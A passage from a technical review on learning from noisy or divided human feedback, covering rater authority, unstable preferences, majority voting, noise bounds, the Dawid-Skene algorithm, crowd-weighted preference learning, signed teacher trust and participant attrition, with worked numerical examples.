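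| Holding authority | A random or representative sample of the public | The rater cast a vote the designers dislike | Count the vote |

Coyne places the project by Ouyang and colleagues in the first row. Those researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and when they hired contractors they set a soft minimum of 75 per cent agreement with their own labels. This is sensible if contractors are supposed to extend the researchers' judgement, but if they are supposed to represent the public, it unfairly screens out people who disagree with the researchers. High inter-annotator agreement is likewise a good sign when raters are all looking for one answer, but there is no reason to expect it from a fair sample of a divided public.

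Coyne argues that a lone annotator gains no authority over a system by being hired to rate it. For raters' disagreement to count as a legitimate vote, they must be a random or representative group, and the developer probably also has to consent to being bound by their decision, which rarely happens explicitly. Three psychiatrists don't meet the first condition, and neither do most crowds of online workers. Coyne also warns that developers who claim to follow experts or the public, while keeping control themselves, can appear to pass on responsibility that is still theirs.

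The right role for people's feedback depends on the question. Coyne recommends evidence from people who know the facts when the question is about a medicine's dose. When the question is whether a phrase is offensive, the evidence should be about what the community thinks. If reasonable people keep disagreeing and no outside standard settles the matter, designers can use their own judgement or let a representative group decide.

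One of Coyne's less straightforward examples is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Coyne treats this as a political decision that calls for public authority, though who won is a matter of fact. This would let a majority vote to have a chatbot withhold a plain fact. However, Coyne says that such a group's discretion need not be unlimited, which might rule this out.

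### Ratings without an opinion behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often have no judgement to give, though all of these roles assume that they do. They draw on research into opinion polls, including a 1964 study in which Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly related. Many respondents apparently had no settled opinion and answered anyway.

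Ghafouri and colleagues place ratings on a spectrum by how much they reveal about what the rater values. Non-attitudes reveal nothing, because the person has no preference. Constructed preferences, which people put together on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, are in the middle. Genuine preferences reveal the most, although even these can be unsettled. Measurement artifacts are a separate category, covering ratings that went wrong because of the task, for example because the rater misunderstood it.

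One proposal is to test whether a preference is genuine by asking the same question again later, rewording it, changing the order of the options, or comparing a person's answers to different questions about the same value. Someone with a genuine preference should be fairly consistent on all four tests. But these tests don't detect people who consistently interpret the question differently. For example, Psychiatrist C, who gave nearly every reply the same mark for boundaries, might pass them easily.

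The researchers applied the first test to PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. They found 44 cases in which the same person gave ratings at least 15 points apart, on a 100-point scale, to identical replies from the same model to identical messages. One person rated "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers classed 25 of the cases (57 per cent) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

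The 57 per cent figure covers only cases already selected for inconsistency, so it doesn't mean that most ratings in PRISM are non-attitudes. The researchers also classified ratings as non-attitudes based partly on whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that every inconsistent rating of a greeting or a thank-you was classified that way. Some of these ratings may be slips, and others may reflect the rest of the conversation, since the same polite reply can be welcome in one chat and irritating in another.

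The rewording test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. Three pairs of requests seemed to the researchers to mean the same thing, but in 16.7 per cent of comparisons within these pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

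In two of the three pairs, the average ratings were no more than about one point apart, so the individual swings cancelled out, as random error does. The two reactor requests averaged 79.6 and 64.7. If they ask for the same thing, the wording shifted people's ratings in the same direction, and adding more raters would not remove the difference.

### What a consistency filter removes

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the more inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. To measure inconsistency, they sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variance of each person's ratings within a theme by the variance of random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. People with ratios below the median,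 who were more consistent, gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the rest.

To see how this could affect a small project, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took the majority verdict, counting ratings above 50 as harmful. Compared with draws from everyone, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when all five came from the more consistent half, and on 11 when all five came from the less consistent half. These counts don't show how the researchers got 18.6 per cent, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

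The bigger problem is that this ratio compares ratings of different prompts. Suppose five prompts mention self-injury, ranging from a request for safety advice to a request for instructions. One person rates all five at 100, while another rates them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Both might repeat their ratings exactly a week later, but if their ratings vary equally on other topics, the second person has the higher ratio and looks less consistent. Yet Ghafouri and colleagues say in their own rewording analysis that a question about self-injury deserves a lower harm rating if the user wants to avoid the risks.

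The filter may therefore keep people who condemn a whole topic and drop those who make distinctions within it, which could also explain part of the 13-point difference. The result is good evidence that the choice of raters affects the verdict, but it does little to show that the filtered verdict is closer to what people value. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. If the raters held authority in Coyne's sense, filtering would also take votes away from the more permissive half.

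### What pooling hides

Pooling many ratings into one label can hide agreement as well as disagreement. Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians about 107 prompts on topics such as religion, language and work. Three people saw each prompt with three chatbot replies and could accept as many as they liked. For 85 prompts (79 per cent), at least two replies each had the support of two or more people. A system that keeps only the most popular reply would discard the others. For example, on a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three people accepted a reply with practical advice, and two also accepted a reply about the tension between the national language and office habits.

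The 79 per cent figure shows that participants accepted most of the replies they saw, but it can't show that the replies appealed to different cultural outlooks. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 replies they judged, or 65 per cent. If every reply had a 65 per cent chance of acceptance each time, whatever it contained, about 80 per cent of prompts would still have two or more replies with majority support. Participants' written reasons are better evidence that the replies appealed to different outlooks, but the paper presents only a few of them.

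Picking a single winner also made the first reply look much more popular than the others. It won on 57 prompts, the second on 36 and the third on 14, although all three had majority support on similar numbers of prompts (79, 80 and 73). Replies tied for first place on 44 prompts, so the tie-breaking rule may explain much of the first reply's lead.

A typical reward model is less crude than this, because it scores every reply and would give two equally popular replies about the same score. But the scores don't show why the replies are equally popular. Suppose half of the raters accept only "1957" as the date of Malaysia's independence and half accept only "1963". The two answers get equal scores, just as they would if everyone accepted both. A developer who sees only the scores can't tell whether either date is acceptable to everyone or whether half of the users will think each date is wrong.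 In the second case, the chatbot should explain both dates. Keeping each person's labels and letting people accept more than one answer would preserve this information.

### Tasks with checkable answers

One reply to these concerns is that a lot of training doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, because developers can check a program by running tests, or a maths answer against a known solution. Ghafouri and colleagues consider the argument that human preferences will matter less as developers train models more on such verifiable rewards. They accept that this may happen, but point out that preferences remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. They also acknowledge that in many preference tasks one response is clearly better, and that people probably do have stable views on these.

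For checkable tasks the reply is strong, and the models that Wen and colleagues trained directly on correctness support it. On such tasks, a lay rater who disagrees with the answer key is normally wrong, so a match rate measures how often raters are right.

Many replies, however, can be only partly checked. If a distressed user asks about the maximum dose of a painkiller, a pharmacist can confirm the number. But the psychiatrists were divided on questions like whether the chatbot should give the number at all, ask first how the user is feeling, or add that it isn't a professional. This is another reason to ask raters separate questions, as Coyne recommends.

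## Estimating the truth from unreliable labels

When a question has a right answer, a developer without an oracle can try to work it out from many imperfect labels. This takes extra data if people's mistakes are random, but extra data may not help at all if people make the same mistakes.

### The price of random error

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, worked out how many examples a learner needs when some labels are wrong. In their example, a trainee customs official learns to recognise smugglers by sight. Someone searches every traveller and tells the trainee who was a smuggler. Each search gives the wrong answer with probability e, independently of the others, perhaps because the searcher missed a hiding place or someone planted goods in an innocent traveller's bag. The trainee has N candidate rules, one of them correct, and picks the rule that disagrees with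 the fewest search results.

Faulty searches make a bad rule harder to tell from the correct one. A rule that is wrong about a share a of travellers disagrees with the search results at the rate

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

while the correct rule disagrees at the rate e. If no search is ever wrong, a rule that misjudges 20 per cent of travellers disagrees with 20 per cent of the results, and the correct rule with none. If 30 per cent of searches are wrong, the figures are 38 and 30 per cent, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 8. Sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of examples, so a gap 0.4 times as wide takes 1/0.4², or 6.25, times as many examples to detect. Angluin and Laird prove that

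m = 2 / [a²(1 − 2e)²] × ln(2N/d)

examples are enough to keep the chance of ending up with a rule worse than a below d. In their example the official should be right about 80 per cent of travellers, with 98 per cent certainty. If there are 1,000 candidate rules, the formula gives:

| Flip rate e | Multiple of the error-free figure | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 580 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 900 |
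| 20% | 2.8 | 1,600 |
| 30% | 6.25 | 3,600 |
| 40% | 25 | 14,400 |
| 45% | 100 | 57,600 |

These numbers are guarantees, and a learner will often need fewer examples. Still, comparisons with the top row understate how many extra examples faulty searches require. A trainee who knows that every search is right can discard a rule the first time it disagrees, so about 54 examples are enough. With faulty searches, a single wrong result could eliminate the correct rule, so the trainee has to count disagreements instead. A method designed for an oracle may depend on this kind of shortcut and fail when people supply the labels.

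The flip rate also has to stay below one half. At one half the labels contain no information, and above it they point to the opposite of the correct rule. Angluin and Laird assume that e is below one half, and nearly every method for combining people's labels relies on some form of the same assumption.

Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, calls independent flips the simplest type of label noise and notes that machine learning experimenters commonly use them, as Lee and colleagues do with a simulated teacher that flips 10 per cent of its labels. Other errors can do far more harm. Angluin and Laird cite a proof that, for a wide range of problems, if an adversary chooses the bad examples and they make up a share *a* of the total, no learner can get its error below *a*. The customs official could therefore cope with random mistakes in 30 per cent of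 searches but not with malicious interference in 20 per cent. Lay supervisors are rarely malicious, but a mistake they repeat in the same situations has some of the same effect, because it makes one particular wrong rule look right.

### What a majority vote gains

A developer can ask several people about each example and take the majority answer, instead of finding more examples. If five people are each right 70 per cent of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority is right 84 per cent of the time. That is the sum of the chances that all five are right (16.8 per cent), exactly four are right (36.0 per cent) and exactly three are right (30.9 per cent). The majority is right 78 per cent of the time with three people, 92 per cent with eleven and 97 per cent with twenty-one.

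Voting is not always the best use of a budget. A vote among five such people cuts the flip rate from 30 to 16 per cent, which reduces the multiple in Angluin and Laird's formula from 6.25 to 2.2. But each example now takes five labels, so the total number of labels is proportional to 11 instead of 6.25. By this formula, a learner that can generalise from one example to another does better with one label on each of many examples. Voting makes more sense when examples are hard to obtain, such as clips that require time on a real robot, or when the developer needs a dependable answer on a particular item. Repeated labels also help identify reliable people.

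The gain depends on independent mistakes. In each row below, every person is right 70 per cent of the time on average:

| How the mistakes fall | Majority of five | Majority of a huge crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Independent on every item | 84% | 100% |
| On half the items, everyone has the same impression, right or wrong | 77% | 85% |
| On every item, everyone has the same impression | 70% | 70% |
| On a fifth of the items each person is right only 10% of the time, and on the rest 85% | 78% | 80% |

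In the last row, adding people makes the labels on the misleading items worse. One person labels such an item correctly one time in ten, a vote among five people is correct less than one time in a hundred, and a vote among a huge crowd is almost never correct. A false belief about the task or a fluent wrong answer can mislead people in this way.

They are also hard to find from the labels alone. About nine people in ten give the same wrong answer, so these items show more agreement than the ordinary ones, where about 85 per cent agree. A developer who keeps only the items with the most agreement would keep all of them. (The filter can fail for other reasons too, as when Metcalf and colleagues selected the most agreed pairs and got worse agents on two of three tasks.)

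### Lay labels on language tasks

Some of the early evidence for combining lay labels comes from *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008), in which Snow, O'Connor and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label text that experts had already labelled. The workers recognised emotion, judged how similar two words are, decided whether one sentence follows from another, put events in order, and picked the sense in which a text uses a word. Their labels agreed closely with the experts' on all five tasks, and the study became a standard reference for the claim that several lay labels together can equal an expert's.

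Any fluent reader can do these tasks, so many of the workers' mistakes were probably slips or borderline judgements, which a vote can correct. The result is much weaker evidence about questions that need a specialist. Judging by the GPQA scores in the section on language models, a skilled non-expert would pick the right one of two answers about 56 per cent of the time, and a specialist about 77 per cent. If non-experts made independent mistakes, a majority vote of five would be right 61 per cent of the time, and it would take nearly 40 of them to match one specialist. These figures are optimistic, because many non-experts are likely to choose the same plausible wrong answer.

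### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

A majority vote counts everyone equally, although one rater may be careful and another may praise almost anything. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates both the right answers and each rater's habits without an answer key. It describes each rater by a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each verdict for each true answer. For praise and blame, the matrix shows how often the rater praises good moves (sensitivity), how often they blame bad ones (specificity) and the two corresponding error rates.

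As an example, Anna, Ben and Carl judge the same 80 moves in the Pac-Man game. Half of the moves are good. Anna is right nine times in ten. Ben and Carl praise every good move, but they also praise half of the bad ones, each choosing independently. The algorithm receives only the verdicts, which fall into six patterns:

| Anna | Ben and Carl | Moves | Of which good | Majority verdict | Algorithm's final probability of "good" |
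|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | Both praise | 37 | 36 | Good | 97% |
| Blame | Both praise | 13 | 4 | Good | 31% |
| Praise | One praises, one blames | 2 | 0 | Good | 0% |
| Blame | One praises, one blames | 18 | 0 | Bad | 0% |
| Praise | Both blame | 1 | 0 | Bad | 0% |
| Blame | Both blame | 9 | 0 | Bad | 0% |

As a rough first guess, the algorithm sets the probability that a move is good to the share of raters who praised it. The 13 moves that only Anna blamed therefore start at two thirds.

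Next, it estimates the confusion matrices from these probabilities, counting a move with a probability of two thirds as two thirds of a good move and one third of a bad one. These fractions add up to 53.3 good moves, of which Anna praised 38.7, so her estimated sensitivity is 72.5 per cent. The same method gives every other entry and the overall share of good moves.

The algorithm then uses the matrices to recalculate the probability for each move. It multiplies the overall share of good moves by the chance that each rater would give the observed verdict on a good move, and does the same for bad moves. For a move that only Anna blamed:

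good: 0.667 × 0.275 × 0.925 × 0.925 = 0.157

bad: 0.333 × 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.051

The new probability of "good" is 0.157 / (0.157 + 0.051), or 76 per cent. The algorithm uses the updated probabilities to re-estimate the matrices, and it repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing. Statisticians call this procedure expectation maximisation.

| | First estimate | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
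| Share of moves that are good | 67% | 50% |
| Anna's sensitivity | 72.5% | 90% |
| Anna's specificity | 95% | 90% |
| Ben's and Carl's sensitivity | 92.5% | 100% |
| Ben's and Carl's specificity | 60% | 50% |

The algorithm's estimates for the 13 disputed moves match the majority vote at first, but the probability that these moves are good falls below one half in the tenth round and eventually settles at 31 per cent. The final verdicts are right on 75 of the 80 moves (94 per cent), compared with 68 (85 per cent) for the majority vote and 72 (90 per cent) for Anna alone. The algorithm does better than Anna, the best rater, because it also uses Ben's and Carl's blame. They never blame a good move, so any move that either of them blames must be bad.

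The verdicts alone can't show which true labels are "good" and which are "bad". Swapping all the true labels and assuming every rater is usually wrong would explain the same 80 rows of verdicts equally well. Starting from the vote shares steers the algorithm towards the version in which most people are usually right.

The algorithm also assumes that, once the true answer is fixed, raters make mistakes independently of one another. Suppose Ben and Carl still praise half of the bad moves, but now the same half, because both misunderstand one danger in the game. Their verdicts are then identical on every move. If their mistakes were independent, they could agree this consistently only by always being right, so the algorithm estimates that they make no mistakes and that Anna has wrongly blamed 22 good moves. Its final labels are right on 60 of the 80 moves, or 75 per cent, which is no better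 than a majority vote and well below Anna's 90 per cent. A method that weighs raters by reliability can therefore give the most weight to raters who make the same mistakes.

### A test on blind spots

Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020), in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, used a version of Dawid-Skene on a different source of unreliable labels. Their agents learn in a simulator that lacks some feature of the real world. For instance, a self-driving car whose simulator had no ambulances can't tell an ambulance from a large white car and keeps driving when it should pull over. A situation as the agent perceives it can correspond to several real situations, and it is a blind spot if the agent's usual action is unacceptable in at least one of them.

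In one test, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. In the "real" version, some of the fruit on the right-hand side is bad, and the agent loses 100 points for standing directly under a bad fruit. The agent can't distinguish good fruit from bad. A simulated oracle can, and it is either strict, accepting only the best action, or lenient, rejecting only the worst mistakes.

The labels are unreliable even though the oracle never errs, because the agent can't tell good fruit from bad. The same position of paddle and fruit may get "acceptable" when the fruit is good and "unacceptable" when it is bad. In some conditions the agent also saw only the oracle's action, with no verdict on its own, and counted any difference as a sign of a mistake, although both actions may have been fine. The researchers gathered the labels for each position, used Dawid-Skene to estimate whether it was a blind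 spot, and trained a classifier to extend the results to other positions. They fitted one confusion matrix for all the labels instead of one per rater, since there was only one oracle.

They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of flagged positions that really are blind spots (precision) with the share of blind spots that get flagged (recall): F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is 1 for a perfect result and low if either share is low. On the positions that had labels, the scores were:

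| How the labels arose | Strict oracle | Lenient oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Random positions, agent's action compared with the oracle's | 0.997 | 0.837 |
| Random positions, direct verdict on the agent's action | 0.996 | 0.825 |
| Oracle plays, agent's action compared with the oracle's | 0.487 | 0.209 |
| Oracle plays, direct verdict on the agent's action | 0.476 | 0.084 |
| Agent plays, oracle corrects it | 0.478 | 0.636 |

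With random positions and a strict oracle, recovery was almost perfect, even when the agent's only evidence was mismatched actions. Scores fell sharply when the oracle demonstrated the game. The direct verdicts remove the confusion between a different action and a bad one, but they didn't raise the scores for demonstrations, so that confusion can't be the main reason for the drop.

The main problem is that the labels rarely cover the area close beneath bad fruit, where the most dangerous blind spots are, because an oracle that plays well moves away from the fruit. Random positions cover the whole board evenly. A lenient oracle makes learning harder because it leaves fewer blind spots to learn from and accepts more actions that differ from its own, so a mismatch is weaker evidence of a blind spot. Corrections, however, work better with a lenient oracle than with a strict one, because the lenient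 oracle lets the agent get closer to danger before stepping in. The strict oracle intervenes at the first departure from perfect play, which keeps the agent on nearly the same path as a demonstration.

Perfect play also led the algorithm to group some safe positions with the blind spots. In the half of the game that matched the simulator, the oracle and the agent always chose the same action, but in other safe positions they sometimes differed. The algorithm had to sort all positions into two groups, so it put those with no mismatches in one group and the other safe positions in the second, along with the blind spots. When the researchers let the demonstrator choose at random among acceptable actions, mismatches occurred in all safe positions, and the algorithm's accuracy rose from 0.477 to 0.929.

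Predicting blind spots more accurately did not always improve the agent's performance, however. The agent could ask the oracle for help wherever it predicted a blind spot. When trained on the perfect demonstrations, it asked 29 per cent of the time and earned about 45 points. When trained on the more varied ones, it asked 15 per cent of the time and lost about 10 points, because the algorithm had underestimated how common blind spots were. The researchers got better results by using some perfect demonstrations to estimate how common blind spots are and varied ones to locate them.

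The study used no human teachers, so it can't show how lay people's mistakes would affect the results. It does show that the method of collecting labels can cause an algorithm for cleaning them up to fail. People who demonstrate a task, or who stop an agent early, will also leave dangerous situations unlabelled, and reweighting the existing labels can't fill that gap.

### Weighting the votes of a crowd

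More recent methods build estimates of reliability into reward learning itself. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, collect preference labels from several people on each pair of clips and weight each person's vote by how it varies with everyone else's. Write each vote as +1 or −1. If mistakes are independent and either clip is equally likely to be the better one, the average product of two people's votes is

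(2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are their accuracies. Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time and someone who is right 60 per cent of the time have an average product of 0.16, while two people at 60 per cent have only 0.04. Accurate people therefore stand out because their votes go together with other people's more strongly. The method computes the covariance matrix of the votes and uses its leading eigenvector, which is the set of weights that best accounts for this pattern. In the ideal case, the person at 90 per cent gets four times the weight of someone at 60.

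Chhan and colleagues simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 people, with error rates mostly between 15 and 40 per cent. They chose this range to resemble an earlier study of human preferences, in which people were wrong 12 to 37 per cent of the time. The weighted vote was more accurate than a simple majority in about 90 per cent of the crowds, usually by no more than four percentage points. Its advantage was largest when people differed most in accuracy. In one crowd of 15, the weighted vote was about four points more accurate, and agents trained on its labels outperformed those trained on majority labels on all three simulated robots. The agents differed much less when trained on labels from a crowd where the two rules were about equally accurate. The agents' average results leave out the best two and worst two of ten runs for each method.

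To decide who is right, the method assumes that mistakes are independent and that most of the crowd wants the same behaviour. Chhan and colleagues also tested it on a simulated crowd in which eleven people wanted a hopping robot to move forward quickly and four wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the weights separated the two groups, with the dividing line at about zero. Once the robot could do both things well, the groups preferred the same clips and the weights no longer separated them.

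A method that can find a minority could help a developer serve it. But the method reverses the vote of anyone whose weight is below zero, so unless the developer looks at the weights and treats the groups separately, those people's votes for higher jumps count as evidence against higher jumps. The developer can't tell from the votes whether those people are mistaken or want something else.

The method also requires everyone to label every pair, which would be expensive with real people. Chhan and colleagues tested it only on simulated people.

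### Using the task's own reward

A learner that also receives some reward from the task has another way to judge its teachers. Policy shaping, the method from the Pac-Man study with volunteers, needs a value for C, the teacher's accuracy. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) extends the method by estimating a separate C for each teacher while the agent learns. Much as Dawid-Skene does, it alternates between estimating which move is probably best in each situation, given how accurate the teachers seem, and estimating how accurate each teacher is, given which moves seem best. The agent's own policy, learned from reward, provides the starting probabilities for the best move.

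The reward therefore helps to show which teachers are right. A teacher who praises moves that turn out to earn high rewards gets a high C, even if most of the other teachers disagree. The method reverses the feedback of a teacher whose C is below one half. One "good" from a teacher whose C is 0.3 makes a move less likely to be the best, by the same factor as one "bad" from a teacher whose C is 0.7. Using the reward makes the method less dependent on a reliable majority, but only where the task has a reward of its own. It would not help with scrambled eggs, where the reward has to come from human judgement. The reward is also least informative at the beginning, when the agent has learned little and needs a teacher most.

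In a small Pac-Man game, the researchers compared this estimate with a fixed assumption that C is 0.8. The teacher's true accuracy was 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. The agent that estimated C did well in every case, while the one with the fixed value did badly when that value was wrong. When the teacher's accuracy was 0.8, the fixed value gave the best result of all, so using the teacher's accuracy when it is known works better than estimating it.

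In the other part of the method, the agent requests feedback after each game on the moves whose chance of being the best is most uncertain. The researchers tested this with four simulated teachers who were right 90, 80, 60 and 30 per cent of the time. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where the agent sets insulin doses, a simulated adult's blood sugar was in the healthy range for 60.6 per cent of training without feedback, 80.4 per cent with feedback on random moves and 88.6 per cent with feedback on the most uncertain ones. Choosing what to ask about made almost no difference on a grid with many safe routes, but it helped more when the agent had to pass through a few narrow gates. Erskine and colleagues suggest that in open grids the agent is often uncertain only because several moves are equally good.

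These comparisons all used the same four teachers, so they measure how much choosing questions well helps, not how much estimating reliability helps. Each simulated teacher's accuracy was also the same in every situation. A person who is right everywhere except near one danger would get a high C, and the learner would trust them near that danger too. Erskine and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work.

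### Reversing a teacher who is consistently wrong

A teacher who always picks the worse clip is as informative as an oracle, provided the learner knows to reverse the labels. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, build this into the Bradley-Terry formula. They give each teacher k a trust value α, and write the probability that the teacher prefers clip A as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−α·(R(A) − R(B)))]

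This is the usual formula with α in place of the rationality constant β, except that α can be negative, which means the teacher tends to choose the clip with less reward. The learner fits the trust values and the reward model at the same time. A teacher's trust value rises when their labels agree with the current reward model and falls when they oppose it, and it can go below zero.

Dawid-Skene's problem with swapped answers also arises here, because changing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the probabilities the same. The labels fit equally well whether three teachers are honest and one is reversed, or three are reversed and one is honest. An agent trained on the wrong version would learn to do the opposite of the task.

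Hosseini and colleagues deal with this through the starting point. They begin with equal trust in everyone and a reward model that gives every clip the same score. The first update then follows the average of all the labels, so the more numerous side sets the direction, and later updates reinforce it. They checked this in 200 simulated runs for each mix of teachers, counting how often the learned reward pointed the right way:

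| Four teachers | Large random starting rewards | All rewards start equal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 18% | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 36% | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 62.5% | 0% |

With the equal start, the method very reliably follows the majority, whether or not the majority is right. In a larger test with ten teachers, it found the right direction in about 99 per cent of runs when reliable teachers outnumbered reversed ones, and in about half of runs when the numbers were equal. Teachers who answered at random had little effect on these results.

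Reversal can help a great deal when its assumption holds. In a task where a simulated robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, with three reliable teachers and one reversed, an agent trained with signed trust reached a success rate of about 85 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for an agent with the true reward. A standard method that treats all teachers as equally reliable stayed near zero. RIME, which filters out suspicious labels one at a time, reached about half the success rate of signed trust. On a walking task with five teachers, the researchers also tried a version that describes each teacher by a probability of giving the right label, as Dawid-Skene does. It learned more slowly and levelled off at a return of about 850, compared with 950 for signed trust.

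Unlike Crowd-PrefRL, the method works when no two teachers label the same pair, because all their labels contribute to one reward model. But the proof that the labels determine the reward, apart from its sign and scale, requires overlapping pairs, so it doesn't cover the robot experiments.

All the teachers were simulated. Among lay supervisors, a teacher whose labels are all reversed, such as someone who has confused the two buttons, is probably rare. The person who thinks firm ground is icy is more typical. She picks the worse route near the holes and the better one everywhere else, so a single trust value would average the two habits. If most of her labels concern other parts of the map, her trust value stays positive and the learner treats her mistakes near the holes as correct. If several teachers share her belief, they may also outnumber the accurate teachers there. Hosseini and colleagues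 list trust that varies with the situation as future work.

### Known answers as an anchor

Hosseini and colleagues also suggest using outside information to determine the direction of the reward. The simplest kind is a set of items with known answers, like the expert-labelled pairs that Yuan and colleagues mixed into their workers' tasks. A few are enough to tell whether a teacher is right more often than wrong. With eleven items, someone who is right 70 per cent of the time will get at least six right in 92 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for someone who is right 30 per cent of the time.

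Shared errors are harder to catch because the known items have to include cases that mislead people. Developers may choose items with obvious answers, and a crowd can label all of these correctly while making the same mistakes on the rest. If a fifth of all items are misleading, as in the voting example, 50 known items drawn at random will include about ten misleading ones. If the crowd gives the same wrong answer to most of those ten, the developer has found a systematic error. The developer still has to work out what the ten have in common before correcting the labels on unchecked items.

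## Participants who drop out or are removed

Developers who test workers on items with known answers usually discard the labels of anyone who gets too many wrong. Other people quit a study, or can't join because they lack some qualification. The average match rate then describes only the people who remain, who may be more accurate, more patient or more like the researchers than the people who started.

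### Four ways to lose data

| What happens | Who decides | What researchers still know |
|---|---|---|
| Screening: people who lack a qualification or fail a test can't take part | The researchers, before the study | Often very little, sometimes not even how many people they turned away |
| Attrition: a participant stops partway | The participant | That person's answers up to that point |
| Exclusion: researchers remove a participant's data | The researchers, during or after the study | Everything that person did |
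| Unanswered item: a participant skips a question and carries on | The participant | That person's other answers |

Losing participants biases an estimate of accuracy only if the loss is related to accuracy. If a server fault wipes the files of ten people in forty, the other thirty are still a fair sample, though a smaller one. If ten people give up because they can't follow the game, those who stay are better than average and the estimate is too high. The estimate can also be too low, for example if the most able people get bored and quit first.

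The form of feedback can affect who stays. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, cite an experiment by Bignold and colleagues in which people who gave instructions kept going longer than people who gave praise and blame. This could distort a comparison of the two forms. Suppose 40 people try each form, and in each group 30 are right 90 per cent of the time and 10 are right 60 per cent of the time. If the ten weaker people tire of giving praise and blame and leave, while everyone who gives instructions stays, the average accuracy is 90 per cent for praise and blame and 82.5 per cent for instructions, even though the two original groups were equally accurate.

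### Forty people start and thirty finish

Suppose forty people start judging an agent's moves and thirty finish, and those thirty match the oracle on 85 per cent of moves on average. If the other ten would have averaged x per cent, the average for all forty is

0.75 × 85 + 0.25 × x

| Assumption about the ten who left | Their average | Average for all forty |
|---|---|---|
| They would have got everything wrong | 0% | 64% |
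| They were guessing between good and bad | 50% | 76% |
| They were like the finishers with the same experience | 80% | 84% |
| They were like the finishers as a whole | 85% | 85% |
| They would have got everything right | 100% | 89% |

The lowest and highest results are bounds that hold no matter why people left. The distance between them equals the share of people missing, here 25 points. If a researcher assumes that the ten would have done at least as well as guessing, the range narrows to between 76 and 89 per cent. That assumption is usually reasonable, but a false belief about the task can make someone do worse than guessing on the moves it affects.

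The row about experience shows how background information can help. Suppose half of the forty had played the game before. Eighteen of those twenty finished, with an average of 90 per cent, while only twelve of the twenty beginners finished, with an average of 77.5 per cent. Beginners are therefore underrepresented among the finishers. Weighting the two groups equally, as in the original forty, gives an average of 84 per cent. This correction works only if the beginners who left were about as good as those who stayed, which is doubtful if they left because they were struggling.

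A developer can also work out how low the missing people's scores would have to be to change a decision. If the developer needs an average of at least 80 per cent, the group falls short only if the ten would have averaged less than 65 per cent. Their answers before they left give some idea of whether this is likely, although people who are about to quit may already have stopped trying.

### People who understand the task and people who turn up

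Whether researchers should remove a participant depends on what they want to find out. A study of how well people teach once they have understood the task can reasonably remove someone who mixed up the praise and blame buttons, because that mistake is weak evidence about their judgement. The same person should stay in a study of how well a system will learn from whoever turns up, because other people who train the system will make the same mistake.

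However, if a developer will apply the same filter when the system is in use, the accuracy of the people who pass is the right figure for the labels the system will receive. The developer also needs to know how many people fail. If the filter discards a quarter of the labels, the developer has to collect about 133 to keep 100.

Attrition also affects how much influence each person has. Metcalf and colleagues paid participants for each pair of clips they judged and let them stop at any time without penalty. Participants gave 138 judgements on average, but the number ranged from 1 to 1,897. The crowd was so large that nobody had much influence overall, but one persistent person can dominate a small crowd. Suppose nine people give 20 labels each and are right 90 per cent of the time, while a tenth gives 320 labels and is right 60 per cent of the time. The average person is right 87 per cent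 of the time, but only 71 per cent of the labels the system learns from are right.

### Removals in practice

Researchers have used very different rules for excluding participants. Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, asked 48 university students and researchers which words in product reviews help to predict a star rating. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, asked online workers to check a system that drew boxes around faces in photographs. The table compares the exclusions in these two studies with those in three studies from earlier sections.

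| Study | Removed | Reason | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 2 of 24 people | Did not follow instructions | 8.3% |
| Honeycutt and colleagues, 2020 | 4 of 157 people | Accuracy below 75% on either the system's correct results or its errors | 2.5% |
| Daee and colleagues | 3 of 48 people | Skipped more than two thirds of the questions or finished in under three minutes | 6.3% |
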